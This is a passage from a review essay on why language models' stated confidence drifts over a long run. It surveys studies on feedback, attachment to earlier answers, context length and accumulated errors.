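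The agents' ratings may also have missed evidence in the transcript. In a small test, Li and colleagues had a second model read unfinished attempts and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through an attempt, its AUROC for predicting failure was .68, compared with .56 for the agent's own ratings. Some of that gap may come from the different prompts, since the agent rated its next step and the second model judged the whole attempt.

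### Whether updates have the right size

A model can respond to results in the right direction and still give some of them too much weight. Psychologists often describe learning from results with a simple rule. If $V$ is the expected success rate and $r$ is the latest result (1 for success, 0 for failure), then

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The Beta benchmark follows the same rule. From Beta(8, 2), the learning rate for the next result is 1/11, whether the result is a success or a failure.

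Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, fitted separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Claude-1.2, now a very old model, made 96 choices between slot machines and saw the payout after each one. Its fitted learning rate was 0.86 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones. People show a weaker version of the same bias. Seven other models of that period also updated asymmetrically.

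These two rates would produce lasting overconfidence. Take a machine that pays out half the time. The expected value stops moving on average when the typical rise equals the typical fall:

$$0.5 \times 0.86\,(1 - V) = 0.5 \times 0.08\,V$$

This gives $V \approx .91$. A reasoner with these learning rates would rate a 50% machine at about 91%, however many results it saw. A similar bias would keep a model's stated confidence high even if it had a full record of its failures.

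But that step from choices to ratings is speculative. Schubert and colleagues inferred the rates from the model's choices, and a habit of sticking with the previous machine would also look like a weak response to losses. The bias reversed for the machine the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt described someone else as making the choices. This disappearance counts against a simple habit of repeating the previous choice, because the record of machines and payouts looks much the same in both prompts. A similar test could be run on confidence ratings by showing a model the same list of right and wrong answers, once as its own and once as another model's.

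Models sometimes give too much weight, rather than too little, to evidence that they are wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that advice against a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would move an ideal Bayesian reasoner's.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether the parts of an update fit together. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also had each model estimate how likely the new measurements were with diabetes and without it, and from these estimates they calculated where the model's own numbers should have led. For example, if a model starts at 30% and treats the new measurements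 as three times as likely with diabetes, it should move to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 3}{0.3 \times 3 + 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

The abstract gives the average gap between the models' actual and calculated probabilities as up to 30%. The detailed results use the mean squared gap, which ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pal and colleagues translate these into mismatches of roughly 24 and 50 points. A mean squared gap of 0.25 could mean that the two probabilities are 50 points apart for every patient, or that they agree for three patients in four and are at opposite ends of the scale for the fourth, which would make the average gap only 25 points.

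For every model except GPT-4o, the model's probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the second set of measurements than before it. This is a more serious fault than updating by the wrong amount. Probabilities calculated from the models' separate estimates did better than the ones the models gave, so the estimates contained useful information that was lost in the final answers.

Pal and colleagues measured confidence from the token probabilities of the models' one-letter answers, T or F, rather than from stated confidence, because the models often refused to state a number. The probability of a whole set of medical measurements is also hard to estimate, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the inconsistency.

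### Comparisons with people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and Claude in five studies, and concluded that the models do not consistently adjust their confidence based on experience. That experience was sometimes little more than having done the task. In the first study, for example, people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games and then, before any game was played, estimated how many of their predictions would be correct.

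That study also shows that steady confidence can be correct. ChatGPT got 66.4% of its predictions right and expected to get 67.1% right. Its accuracy varied from week to week with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, while its estimates varied by only 2.2. This may look like a failure to adjust, but with about 14 games a week, luck alone would make the accuracy of a 66.4% forecaster vary by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.664 \times 0.336}{14}} \approx 12.6 \text{ points}$$

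There was probably nothing for ChatGPT to adjust to. Bard, by contrast, expected 65.7% and got 56.7%, and people expected 58.7% and got 60.6%.

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compares people with GPT-4 across several task formats. People's confidence closely followed changes in their accuracy, while GPT-4's did so only weakly, even though GPT-4 was more accurate. Accuracy changed because the tasks differed, so the finding is more about sensitivity to difficulty than about learning from past results. The contracts experiment had no human participants, so a direct comparison would need to show people and models the same answers, marked right or wrong, and measure how much their next confidence ratings change.

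### Training on eventual outcomes

Feedback can also reach a model through training, before the conversation begins. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text-based game. The model stated a confidence at every step, and the training software compared each rating with the final outcome of that attempt. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the basic reward is

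$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward is highest, on average, when the rating is honest. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, a rating of 20% earns 0.84 on average, while a rating of 80% earns 0.48.

Across four versions of the reward, training lowered the model's mean confidence from 47.5% to between 8 and 16%, and expected calibration error fell from .419 to between .053 and .115. Training that rewarded only the correct output format did not produce this improvement. Hathidara points out that much of the gain comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The ratings also became a better guide to which tasks were difficult at the outset, but not to which attempts at the same task would succeed, though this did improve early in attempts in a second game.

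Position in a run can itself be evidence of whether the run will succeed. In this experiment, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but they accounted for only 5.7% of all steps, so failed attempts must have lasted about four times as long on average. An agent that is still working after many steps is therefore probably failing, and its confidence should be lower than at the start. Reaching question 60 in a quiz with a fixed number of questions provides no such evidence.

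The untrained model's first ratings were also uninformative. In a separate check with greedy decoding, the model stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After it saw the game's response to its first action, its ratings began to differ between the tasks it would solve and those it would fail. A change from a default number to a considered one would count as drift, but it can mean the ratings have become more useful.

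Outcome training should reduce drift caused by a wrong prior, because the model no longer has to learn its success rate during the run. Hathidara didn't test whether this training reduces copying or other causes of drift. *DualStake* (2026) describes similar training for research agents, with one rating for the evidence and another for the answer. Separate ratings would avoid the ambiguity in Li and colleagues' study, where a single series of numbers may have covered both.

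### Separating a result from the text that reports it

A reported failure also adds text to the transcript, and that text can itself affect the model. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that had just made a faulty tool call and received an error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from .06 before the attempt to .54 after the error message.

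To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. Most of the effect remained, because the presence of the failed call in the transcript accounted for 83% of it. The news that the call had failed slightly increased repetition in one setting and slightly reduced it in the other. Gumaan measured actions in very small models, so the percentages may not apply to confidence ratings in large ones. Experiments on feedback and confidence still need a similar control, in which every answer gets a neutral reply such as "Answer recorded".

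Without that comparison, the contracts experiment shows only that some models' ratings can fall when the transcript contains failures and a warning about overconfidence. If the results had been left out, the same ratings might have stayed flat or risen. If they would have risen, the feedback had a larger effect than the fall suggests.

Feedback studies still help narrow down the causes of drift in runs without results. A model whose ratings barely change after several reported failures is unlikely to infer from the questions alone that it is doing badly. If GPT 4.1's ratings drifted in an unmarked quiz, copying or the growing conversation would therefore be a better first guess than belief updating. The Sonnet models' ratings can fall after reported failures, so belief updating remains a possible cause for them, and a flat average in an unmarked quiz would not mean that their ratings can't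 change.

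## Attachment to earlier answers and rating by comparison

A model could rate its tenth answer differently from its first without copying old ratings or learning about its accuracy. It may favour answers because they are its own, judge each answer against the ones before it, or treat a repeated question as a sign that the user wants a different answer.

### Showing and hiding a model's own answer

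People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests language models for the same bias. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and several co-authors published a journal version with the same main findings in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

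The model, in most of the experiments Google's open Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers set the wrong options so that it would be right about three-quarters of the time. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt varied in three ways:

- It showed the model's first answer or put "xx" in its place.
- It reported that another language model, which didn't really exist, agreed or disagreed with the first answer, or it hid the other model's answer as well.
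- It put the other model's accuracy at between 50%, which is chance, and 100%.

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. The researchers measured confidence as the adjusted token probability of the option Gemma initially chose, not as a number it stated. They compared this with the confidence of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that starts from Gemma's initial confidence and treats the stated accuracy as correct.

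| Advice | First answer | Changes of mind | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | About 12% | +0.1 points |
| None | Shown | 0% | +21.0 points |
| Agrees | Hidden | Near 0% | +5.1 points |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +9.0 points |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −30.0 points |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | +8.6 points |

(The 12% follows from the reported average of 32.5% for the three conditions with the answer hidden.) Without advice and with the answer hidden, average confidence did not change. Showing the answer raised it by 21 points, although the prompt added no new information about the city.

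Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If an ideal reasoner is 70% sure of option b and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a, its confidence in b should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 50\%$$

The ratio of 2.58 given earlier for opposing advice, from trials with the answer hidden, would take Gemma's confidence to about 18% in this example. The ratio was 2.0 with the answer shown, after a correction for the boost from seeing it, and only 1.1 for advice that agreed. These ratios are somewhat shaky because the ideal change is zero for an adviser at chance level, which leaves the ratio undefined. The 30-point gap in the table doesn't have this problem. Gemma also followed worthless advice. When its answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below about 77%, it switched more than half the time on the advice of an adviser with 50% accuracy.

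GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

### Is the model attached to the answer or copying it?

A visible answer might affect the model only because the model copies it. To test this, the researchers used a task the model always got right, deciding which of two numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account. But weak copying has the least effect on easy questions. If a model can barely tell which latitude is right, a slight tendency to copy the visible answer could still decide its choice.

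Another experiment is harder to explain by copying. When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model departed from the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The evidence would justify giving more weight to the other model's answer than to the model's own earlier one. A model's own earlier answer adds little that it couldn't work out again from the question, whereas agreement from another fairly accurate model is a reason to be more confident.

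The bias also appears when the model doesn't need to recall facts from training. When the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, the model changed its answer 17.2% of the time with its earlier answer visible and 33.2% of the time with it hidden.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect in stated confidence by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. They tested all four options of each multiple-choice question, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers it was rating. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198 and 315% for answers in the model's turn and between 135 and 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for the ratings.

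The effect varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B rated answers 1.5 percentage points higher when they appeared in its own turn than when they appeared in the user's, GPT-5.2 rated them 11 points higher, and Qwen3 30B rated them 35 points higher. The wording of the prompts may account for part of the difference, because they asked about "your answer" in the first case and "the answer" in the second. A wish to please the user can't explain the effect, because that would raise ratings for the user's answers.

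### When attachment would cause drift

Attachment to its own answers raises a model's confidence, but it doesn't necessarily make confidence rise over a run. In a quiz, the model rates each answer just after writing it, so attachment affects answer 1 as much as answer 100. If attachment adds 15 points to a rating that would otherwise be 70%, the model states 85% both times. It also states 85% in a fresh context, so comparing the run with that baseline doesn't reveal the increase.

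Attachment could cause upward drift only if the boost grew as more of the model's own answers accumulated, or if the run kept returning to the same answer. In the second case, most of the rise should come when the model first sees its answer again, with little change after that unless it adds new arguments. The debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* fit this account, because each model kept adding arguments for its own side. Claude's falling confidence in Harshavardhan's open-ended conversations doesn't fit, because the growing text there was also Claude's own.

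To test whether attachment to earlier answers raises a model's ratings of new ones, an experimenter could attribute the earlier answers in a transcript to another model. If the ratings still rise just as much, attachment isn't the cause.

### Confidence as willingness to commit

A rating may also reflect something other than how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than calibrated token probabilities did. But for each of the four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for those probabilities.

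Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another step would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The main measure is the difference between how well the rating predicts this decision and how well it predicts correctness:

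$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average difference was .16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities.

Ratings could predict a model's decisions to give or withhold answers better than they predict correctness, even if they were purely estimates of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it would rate below 60%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each phrase-based rating that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC .64) but predicted correctness only at chance level (median .49). This is fairly good evidence that the ratings contain something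 besides an estimate of correctness, provided that token probability captures most of the model's information about its answer. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, where the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

The tendency to commit also seems to form mostly after the model answers. In Gemma 4, Kumaran could predict the later decision with an AUROC of .94 from the model's internal state just after the answer, compared with .68 from its state before the answer. The state just after the answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only .66.

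If ratings partly reflect how willing a model is to commit to an answer, anything that makes it more or less cautious during a run could change its stated confidence without changing its accuracy. Ratings could rise or fall, but the share of answers the model would withhold should change with them. If ratings rose by 10 points and the model still withheld just as many answers, a change in willingness would be an unlikely cause.

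### Falling confidence in people

People's confidence can fall over a series of judgments even when they get no feedback. Umphres and Minson's *Confidence in Context* (2020) found this in seven experiments with 5,484 people. *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making* (Umphres, 2020) describes one in which 192 people estimated the weights of nine zoo animals from photographs shown in random order. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each estimate was within 10% of the true weight.

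Average confidence fell from 2.94 on the first animal to 2.76 on the ninth, a drop of about 4.5% of the scale's range. Fatigue didn't seem to explain the fall. People spent about a second less on each successive estimate and their errors grew slightly, but the time they spent didn't predict their confidence, and the fall remained after an adjustment for time and error. The same fall appeared in later experiments with other ways of asking, with payments for truthful ratings and with unrelated topics. People who were asked to predict the pattern got it wrong.

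Only 9% of the weight estimates were close enough, so people may have lost confidence simply because they noticed how hard the task was. *Confidence in Context* reports that several explanations of this kind, in which uncertainty about earlier judgments carries over to later ones, don't appear to account for the effect.

Umphres and Minson's own explanation is that people rate each judgment by comparing it with an earlier one. After making an estimate, they forget the evidence against it faster than the evidence for it, so the estimate seems more certain in hindsight. The next estimate then seems less certain, and they rate it lower.

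A simple formula shows what this would do over a run. Let $s_t$ be the stated rating of answer $t$, $e_t$ how certain the answer seems when the person gives it, and $\delta$ how much more certain it seems in hindsight. If people adjust their last rating by the difference they perceive,

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + e_{t+1} - (e_t + \delta)$$

and therefore

$$s_t = s_1 + (e_t - e_1) - (t-1)\,\delta$$

If every answer seems 60% certain at the time and $\delta$ is 2 points, the first rating is 60% and the tenth is 42%. If $\delta$ is zero, the average rating over many shuffled runs stays flat. Comparison therefore produces drift only when there is an error in how earlier answers look in hindsight.

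Language models may not make that error. A person has to remember why an earlier estimate seemed doubtful, but a model's transcript still contains everything it wrote. If a model nevertheless overestimates how certain its earlier answers were, its later ratings should fall, and if it underestimates this, they should rise. The human results are therefore a reason to test whether models rate by comparison, but a poor basis for predicting which way their ratings will move.

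Editing the history can test whether a model rates by comparison. Suppose the model rated answer 12 at 80%, and an experimenter then replaces the question and answer with a harder question and a shakier answer but leaves the 80% in place. The rating of answer 13 would stay the same if the model copies its earlier ratings, and fall if it judges the quiz by its questions. It would rise if the model compares answers, because answer 13 now looks better than an answer that got 80%.

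### Ratings of feelings with earlier ratings in view

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) varied whether a model could see its earlier ratings, though they didn't measure confidence. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 did this under three conditions: one amount per prompt, one amount at a time with their earlier ratings visible, and all amounts in one prompt. Each model completed 30 runs per condition.

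The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to $x^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the amount of money. When $\rho$ is 1, ratings are proportional to the amount. With a smaller exponent, a win of £10 feels less than ten times as good as a win of £1.

| Condition | Exponent $\rho$ | Rating of £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| One amount per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times |
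| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| All amounts together | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times |

The models' ratings differed more clearly between amounts when the models could see their earlier ratings. This fits comparison better than copying, which should have made the ratings of different amounts more alike. A second experiment with rises and falls in stock prices gave the same order of results. Copying may still have played some part, because the runs with earlier ratings in view differed widely. In some, the ratings were close to proportional, while in others they hardly varied with the amount. A few early ratings could set the scale for the rest of a run, through either copying or comparison.

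It's uncertain whether confidence would behave the same way. The prompt includes the amount of money, so a model can easily calculate that £10 is ten times £1, whereas a quiz question doesn't come with a number for its difficulty. Marks and Vollberg also report curves for whole runs, not changes from one position to the next.

If a model rates each answer by comparing it with earlier ones, its ratings should spread out over a run. Many models give most of their ratings near the top of the scale, so spreading out would probably lower the average. AUROC should improve if the new differences between ratings correspond to real differences in accuracy. Ratings that converge on a single number during a run would be evidence against this explanation.

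### Repeated questions as a hint

When a teacher repeats a question right after a pupil has answered it, the pupil usually suspects the answer was wrong. A model trained on human conversations might likewise treat a repeated question as a sign of error and lower its stated confidence, or it might change the number in whichever direction the user seems to want.

One informal experiment posted on a forum seemed to show this. The poster asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers will solve AI alignment before 2040, and described the audience as a researcher or a policymaker. For each audience, some prompts also told GPT-4o that it was trying to reassure that person, which raised the initial estimates by nearly 30%. When the poster repeated a prompt within the same conversation, the estimates fell if the prompt mentioned reassurance and rose if it didn't. The poster thought the model treated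 the repetition as a sign that the user wanted a different number.

This is an anecdote about one model, and the post doesn't give the size of the changes within conversations. The higher estimates fell and the lower ones rose, so they may have been moving towards a common middle value as the reassurance instruction lost influence. The model was also forecasting an event rather than rating one of its own answers.

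A more systematic test from 2024 found no reliable effect of repetition on accuracy. It used five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and included each reading-comprehension question one, three or five times in a single prompt. Accuracy rose by up to 6%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the hint explanation, because the model hadn't answered yet, so the repetition was no sign that the user was dissatisfied.

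Gemma's behaviour in the latitude experiment is better evidence. The second prompt included a fairly strong hint, "You can change your original answer if you want". Yet when Gemma could see its original answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence rose. In the same experiment, it readily changed its answer when faced with explicit disagreement, so an invitation to reconsider was not enough on its own.

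In a quiz of 100 different questions, only the request for a rating repeats. A model might take the repetition as a sign that the user wants the numbers to vary, but it could equally see it as part of the format. An experimenter could test this by stating at the start that software will request a rating after every answer, whatever the answer is. If the ratings drift just as much with this explanation as without it, the model probably isn't responding to a guess about what the user wants.

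## Conversation length and accumulated errors

By question 100 of a quiz, the transcript is much longer than it was at question 1 and probably contains several wrong answers. The extra text might raise or lower the model's stated confidence regardless of what it contains. It might also make the model worse at answering. In that case stated confidence should fall, and it would be a fault if the average stayed flat.

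### An empty turn in place of a hint

The placebo test in the guessing games of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing length alone. The clues about the hidden object were yes-or-no answers, and those about the city were open-ended. The conversations averaged seven or eight turns. The researchers took a conversation at some turn and compared three versions of it:

- the conversation up to that point
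- the same conversation with the next real hint added
- the same conversation with a placebo added, such as "Does the city contain buildings?" and the answer "Yes"

The researchers had each model guess the answer in each version and measured its confidence in that guess. They tested two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 72 billion). Four of the five confidence measures are familiar: stated confidence with and without written reasoning, agreement across repeated samples, and P(True). The fifth, P(Sufficient), is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to establish the answer.

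Four models, five measures and two games make 40 comparisons. The real hint changed confidence significantly in 27 of them and the placebo in 18. If the placebo had no effect, chance would produce about two significant changes. But the placebo's 18 changes include both rises and falls. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the four models and calculated from the paper's figures.

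| Measure | Objects: placebo | Objects: hint | Cities: placebo | Cities: hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Stated confidence, with reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Agreement across samples | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

The clearest rise in confidence with the turn number alone was in P(True), and it occurred only in the city game. In the smaller Llama model, P(True) rose by 11.8 points after a placebo and 9.7 points after a real hint. In the object game, agreement across samples also rose significantly after a placebo in two models.

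Stated confidence did not change in a consistent direction. Across models, games and prompts, it fell after the placebo in nine cases and rose in seven. It was also erratic after real hints: Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 9.3 points after an informative hint about the city. When the smaller Llama model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence showed almost no upward trend over whole conversations of real hints, even as the clues accumulated. In *Not One Belief*, the direction also depended on the model.

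These results count against a strong, general effect of length on stated confidence. They can't rule out a weak one, because the experiment adds only one empty turn. A shift of 0.1 points per answer would be far too small to detect here, but it would total 10 points over 100 answers.

The placebo may not be entirely neutral either. One of the questions in the object game is "Is it what it is?", and such a clue might suggest that the useful ones have run out, which could explain why P(Sufficient) fell. Zhang and colleagues treat the fall as evidence that this measure tracks information, but an empty hint adds no information, so ideally P(Sufficient) would not change. In the larger Qwen model, a real city hint lowered P(Sufficient) slightly more than the placebo did.

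Changing the form of the conversation while keeping the information the same affected stated confidence more than adding an empty turn did. When the researchers condensed the city clues into a short summary, the smaller Llama model's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73%, while the larger one's rose from 81% to 88%. Accuracy hardly changed with the format.

### The same reasoning rated in different contexts

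In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that adding longer text to the context raised stated confidence. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They took Qwen3-32B's working on 500 competition maths problems, removed the last 64 tokens from each, and asked for a confidence rating at that point. The model rated the same unfinished working in several contexts: with only the problem, after 128 or 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and after one unrelated maths problem with its solution.

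The model rated its confidence with the ten phrases described earlier and usually chose one of the top two, "Highly likely" or "Almost certain". The table shows the share of solutions it rated "Almost certain".

| Context in which the model wrote the working | Rated with the problem only | After 128 tokens of Shakespeare | After 16,000 tokens | After one earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
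| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After one earlier problem | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

In every row, the plain context gave the lowest share. The working is identical across each row, so its quality can't explain the difference.

The table also shows what would happen at the second question of a quiz, where the model both writes and rates its working with the first question in view. The share of top ratings rises from 62.0% to 70.5%, the net result of two opposing changes. When the model rates the working from the second question with only that question in view, it gives fewer top ratings (46.8% instead of 62.0%). Putting the first question back in view during rating then raises the share by 23.7 points.

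The change in average confidence is much smaller than these shares suggest. If "Highly likely" stands for 85% and "Almost certain" for 95%, the middles of their ranges, the average rises from

$$85 + 10 \times 0.620 = 91.2\% \quad\text{to}\quad 85 + 10 \times 0.705 \approx 92.1\%$$

or less than one point. Even 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare raise the rating of the original working by less than three points. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly chose between 98 and 99, and the average hardly moved. These ratings were close to their ceiling, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size. An operator who checks every answer rated below "Almost certain" would still check only 30% of them instead of 38%.

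### Shorter reasoning and fewer checks

Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less about a problem when other text precedes it. They tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, on 400 olympiad maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. Adding one unrelated problem beforehand shortened the reasoning in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, by up to 74%. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking on the olympiad problems. Accuracy fell in all ten combinations, by 0.3 to 8.4 points, with an average drop of 3.8.

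With an earlier problem in its context, Qwen3-32B wrote shorter reasoning, and most of the reduction came after it had found an answer. The reasoning up to its first candidate answer was only 5.5% shorter, but the rest, where the model tends to check its result, was 21.1% shorter.

To test whether the context itself suppresses checking, the researchers had Qwen3-32B continue the same nearly finished reasoning for another 64 tokens. With only the problem in context, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases. After 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46%, and the share of continuations containing "Wait", which often introduces a check, fell from 11% to 5%. The effect also grew with the number of earlier exchanges in a conversation. Qwen3.5-27B ended its reasoning in 12% of cases with only the problem in context, 19% after one earlier exchange and 29% after four.

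Extra context may raise the model's confidence in a partial solution, so that it stops checking and makes more mistakes. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show that higher confidence causes the shorter reasoning. Both could result from a context unlike those in the model's training data.

Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text added. After this training, the model's reasoning was nearly as long following 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation (2,606 tokens) as without it (2,869 tokens). Its accuracy on 500 maths problems still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%, slightly more than the original model's fall from 94.5% to 89.1%.

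### When the added text is about the question

Text on the same topic can move a model's ratings much further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other on moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 then changed its answer 54.7% of the time. Its position moved away from its starting side by an average of 29 points, on a scale from 0 (full agreement with one side) to 100 (full agreement with the other).

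Part of that average could be noise. A model that starts at 95 can move only 5 points further towards its own side but 95 points away from it, so random variation alone would produce a positive figure. The scale also measures agreement with a position, not confidence that an answer is correct.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of length, since the added text consists of arguments or relevant reading. But when one model used persuasion techniques on another for two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early. If length steadily shifted positions, they would have kept changing in later rounds. Like the debates described earlier, though, these conversations are a poor guide to how a model behaves in a quiz of unrelated questions.

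### Planted errors and later accuracy

A model's accuracy can also fall during a run because its own mistakes remain in the transcript. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

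All but the smallest of the seven open models they tested first got the opening step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If every turn were equally hard, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, because

$$0.955^{15} \approx 0.50$$

But accuracy fell as the run went on. Either the longer transcript or the errors in it could have caused this.

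To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the preceding total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contains no errors, any remaining loss of accuracy must come from length. The models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost some accuracy, but three much larger ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and a higher error rate lowered it more, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest an explanation close to pattern continuation, in which a model trained to produce likely text assigns a higher probability to another mistake after a history full of mistakes.

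Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers propose that this may be because training rewards these models for completing the task more than for producing likely text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the transcript. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the reasoning they inspected. Prompting Gemma 3 models to work step by step did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely, and telling models to recheck the total had mixed results.

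Reasoning models may therefore avoid this cause of declining accuracy but still suffer from the shorter reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues found. Irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output by 53% with reasoning on and only 19% with it off.

Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped models without reasoning. This would also suit a quiz, where new answers do not depend on old ones. But it would remove the old confidence ratings too, so if the ratings stopped drifting, the cause of the drift could have been the model copying its earlier ratings rather than accumulated errors.

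### Later tests of accumulated errors

A running total depends on every earlier turn, but a quiz answer usually doesn't. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured the two kinds of work separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 short records in a row while its answers stayed in the transcript. For each record, it updated a counter, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

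Over 20 runs, the rate of errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of the later duplicates were harder to recognise because they repeated records from much further back. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers were about 1.3 times as frequent in the second half, but the uncertainty range included no change. Copying and adding are more like a quiz of unrelated questions than recognising duplicates is, so accuracy in a quiz may fall less than it did in the running-total task.

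Serval also planted a counter value that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still carrying the error 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct value preceded each message, the model usually corrected itself after one step. The error's persistence is weak evidence of mindless copying, because keeping count normally means building on the last value, while a confidence rating doesn't need to be based on the previous one.

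The wording of a recorded error can matter more than the fact that it occurred. In Gumaan's experiments with very small models, a second recorded failure of the same tool call made the model much more likely to repeat it, and a third added little. Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed nearly all of the effect. The wrong answers in a quiz differ from one another, so the tendency to repeat any one of them should be weaker.

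Removing errors from a model's history doesn't always help. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks in which another model had saved a wrong value. The two models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the earlier model had saved the right value, while leaving the wrong value in the database, lowered accuracy on the remaining items from 50% to 44%. A quiz has no such database, so correcting old answers in its transcript should be safer. A truthful note would also give the model feedback, which could itself change its confidence.

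### How far confidence ought to fall

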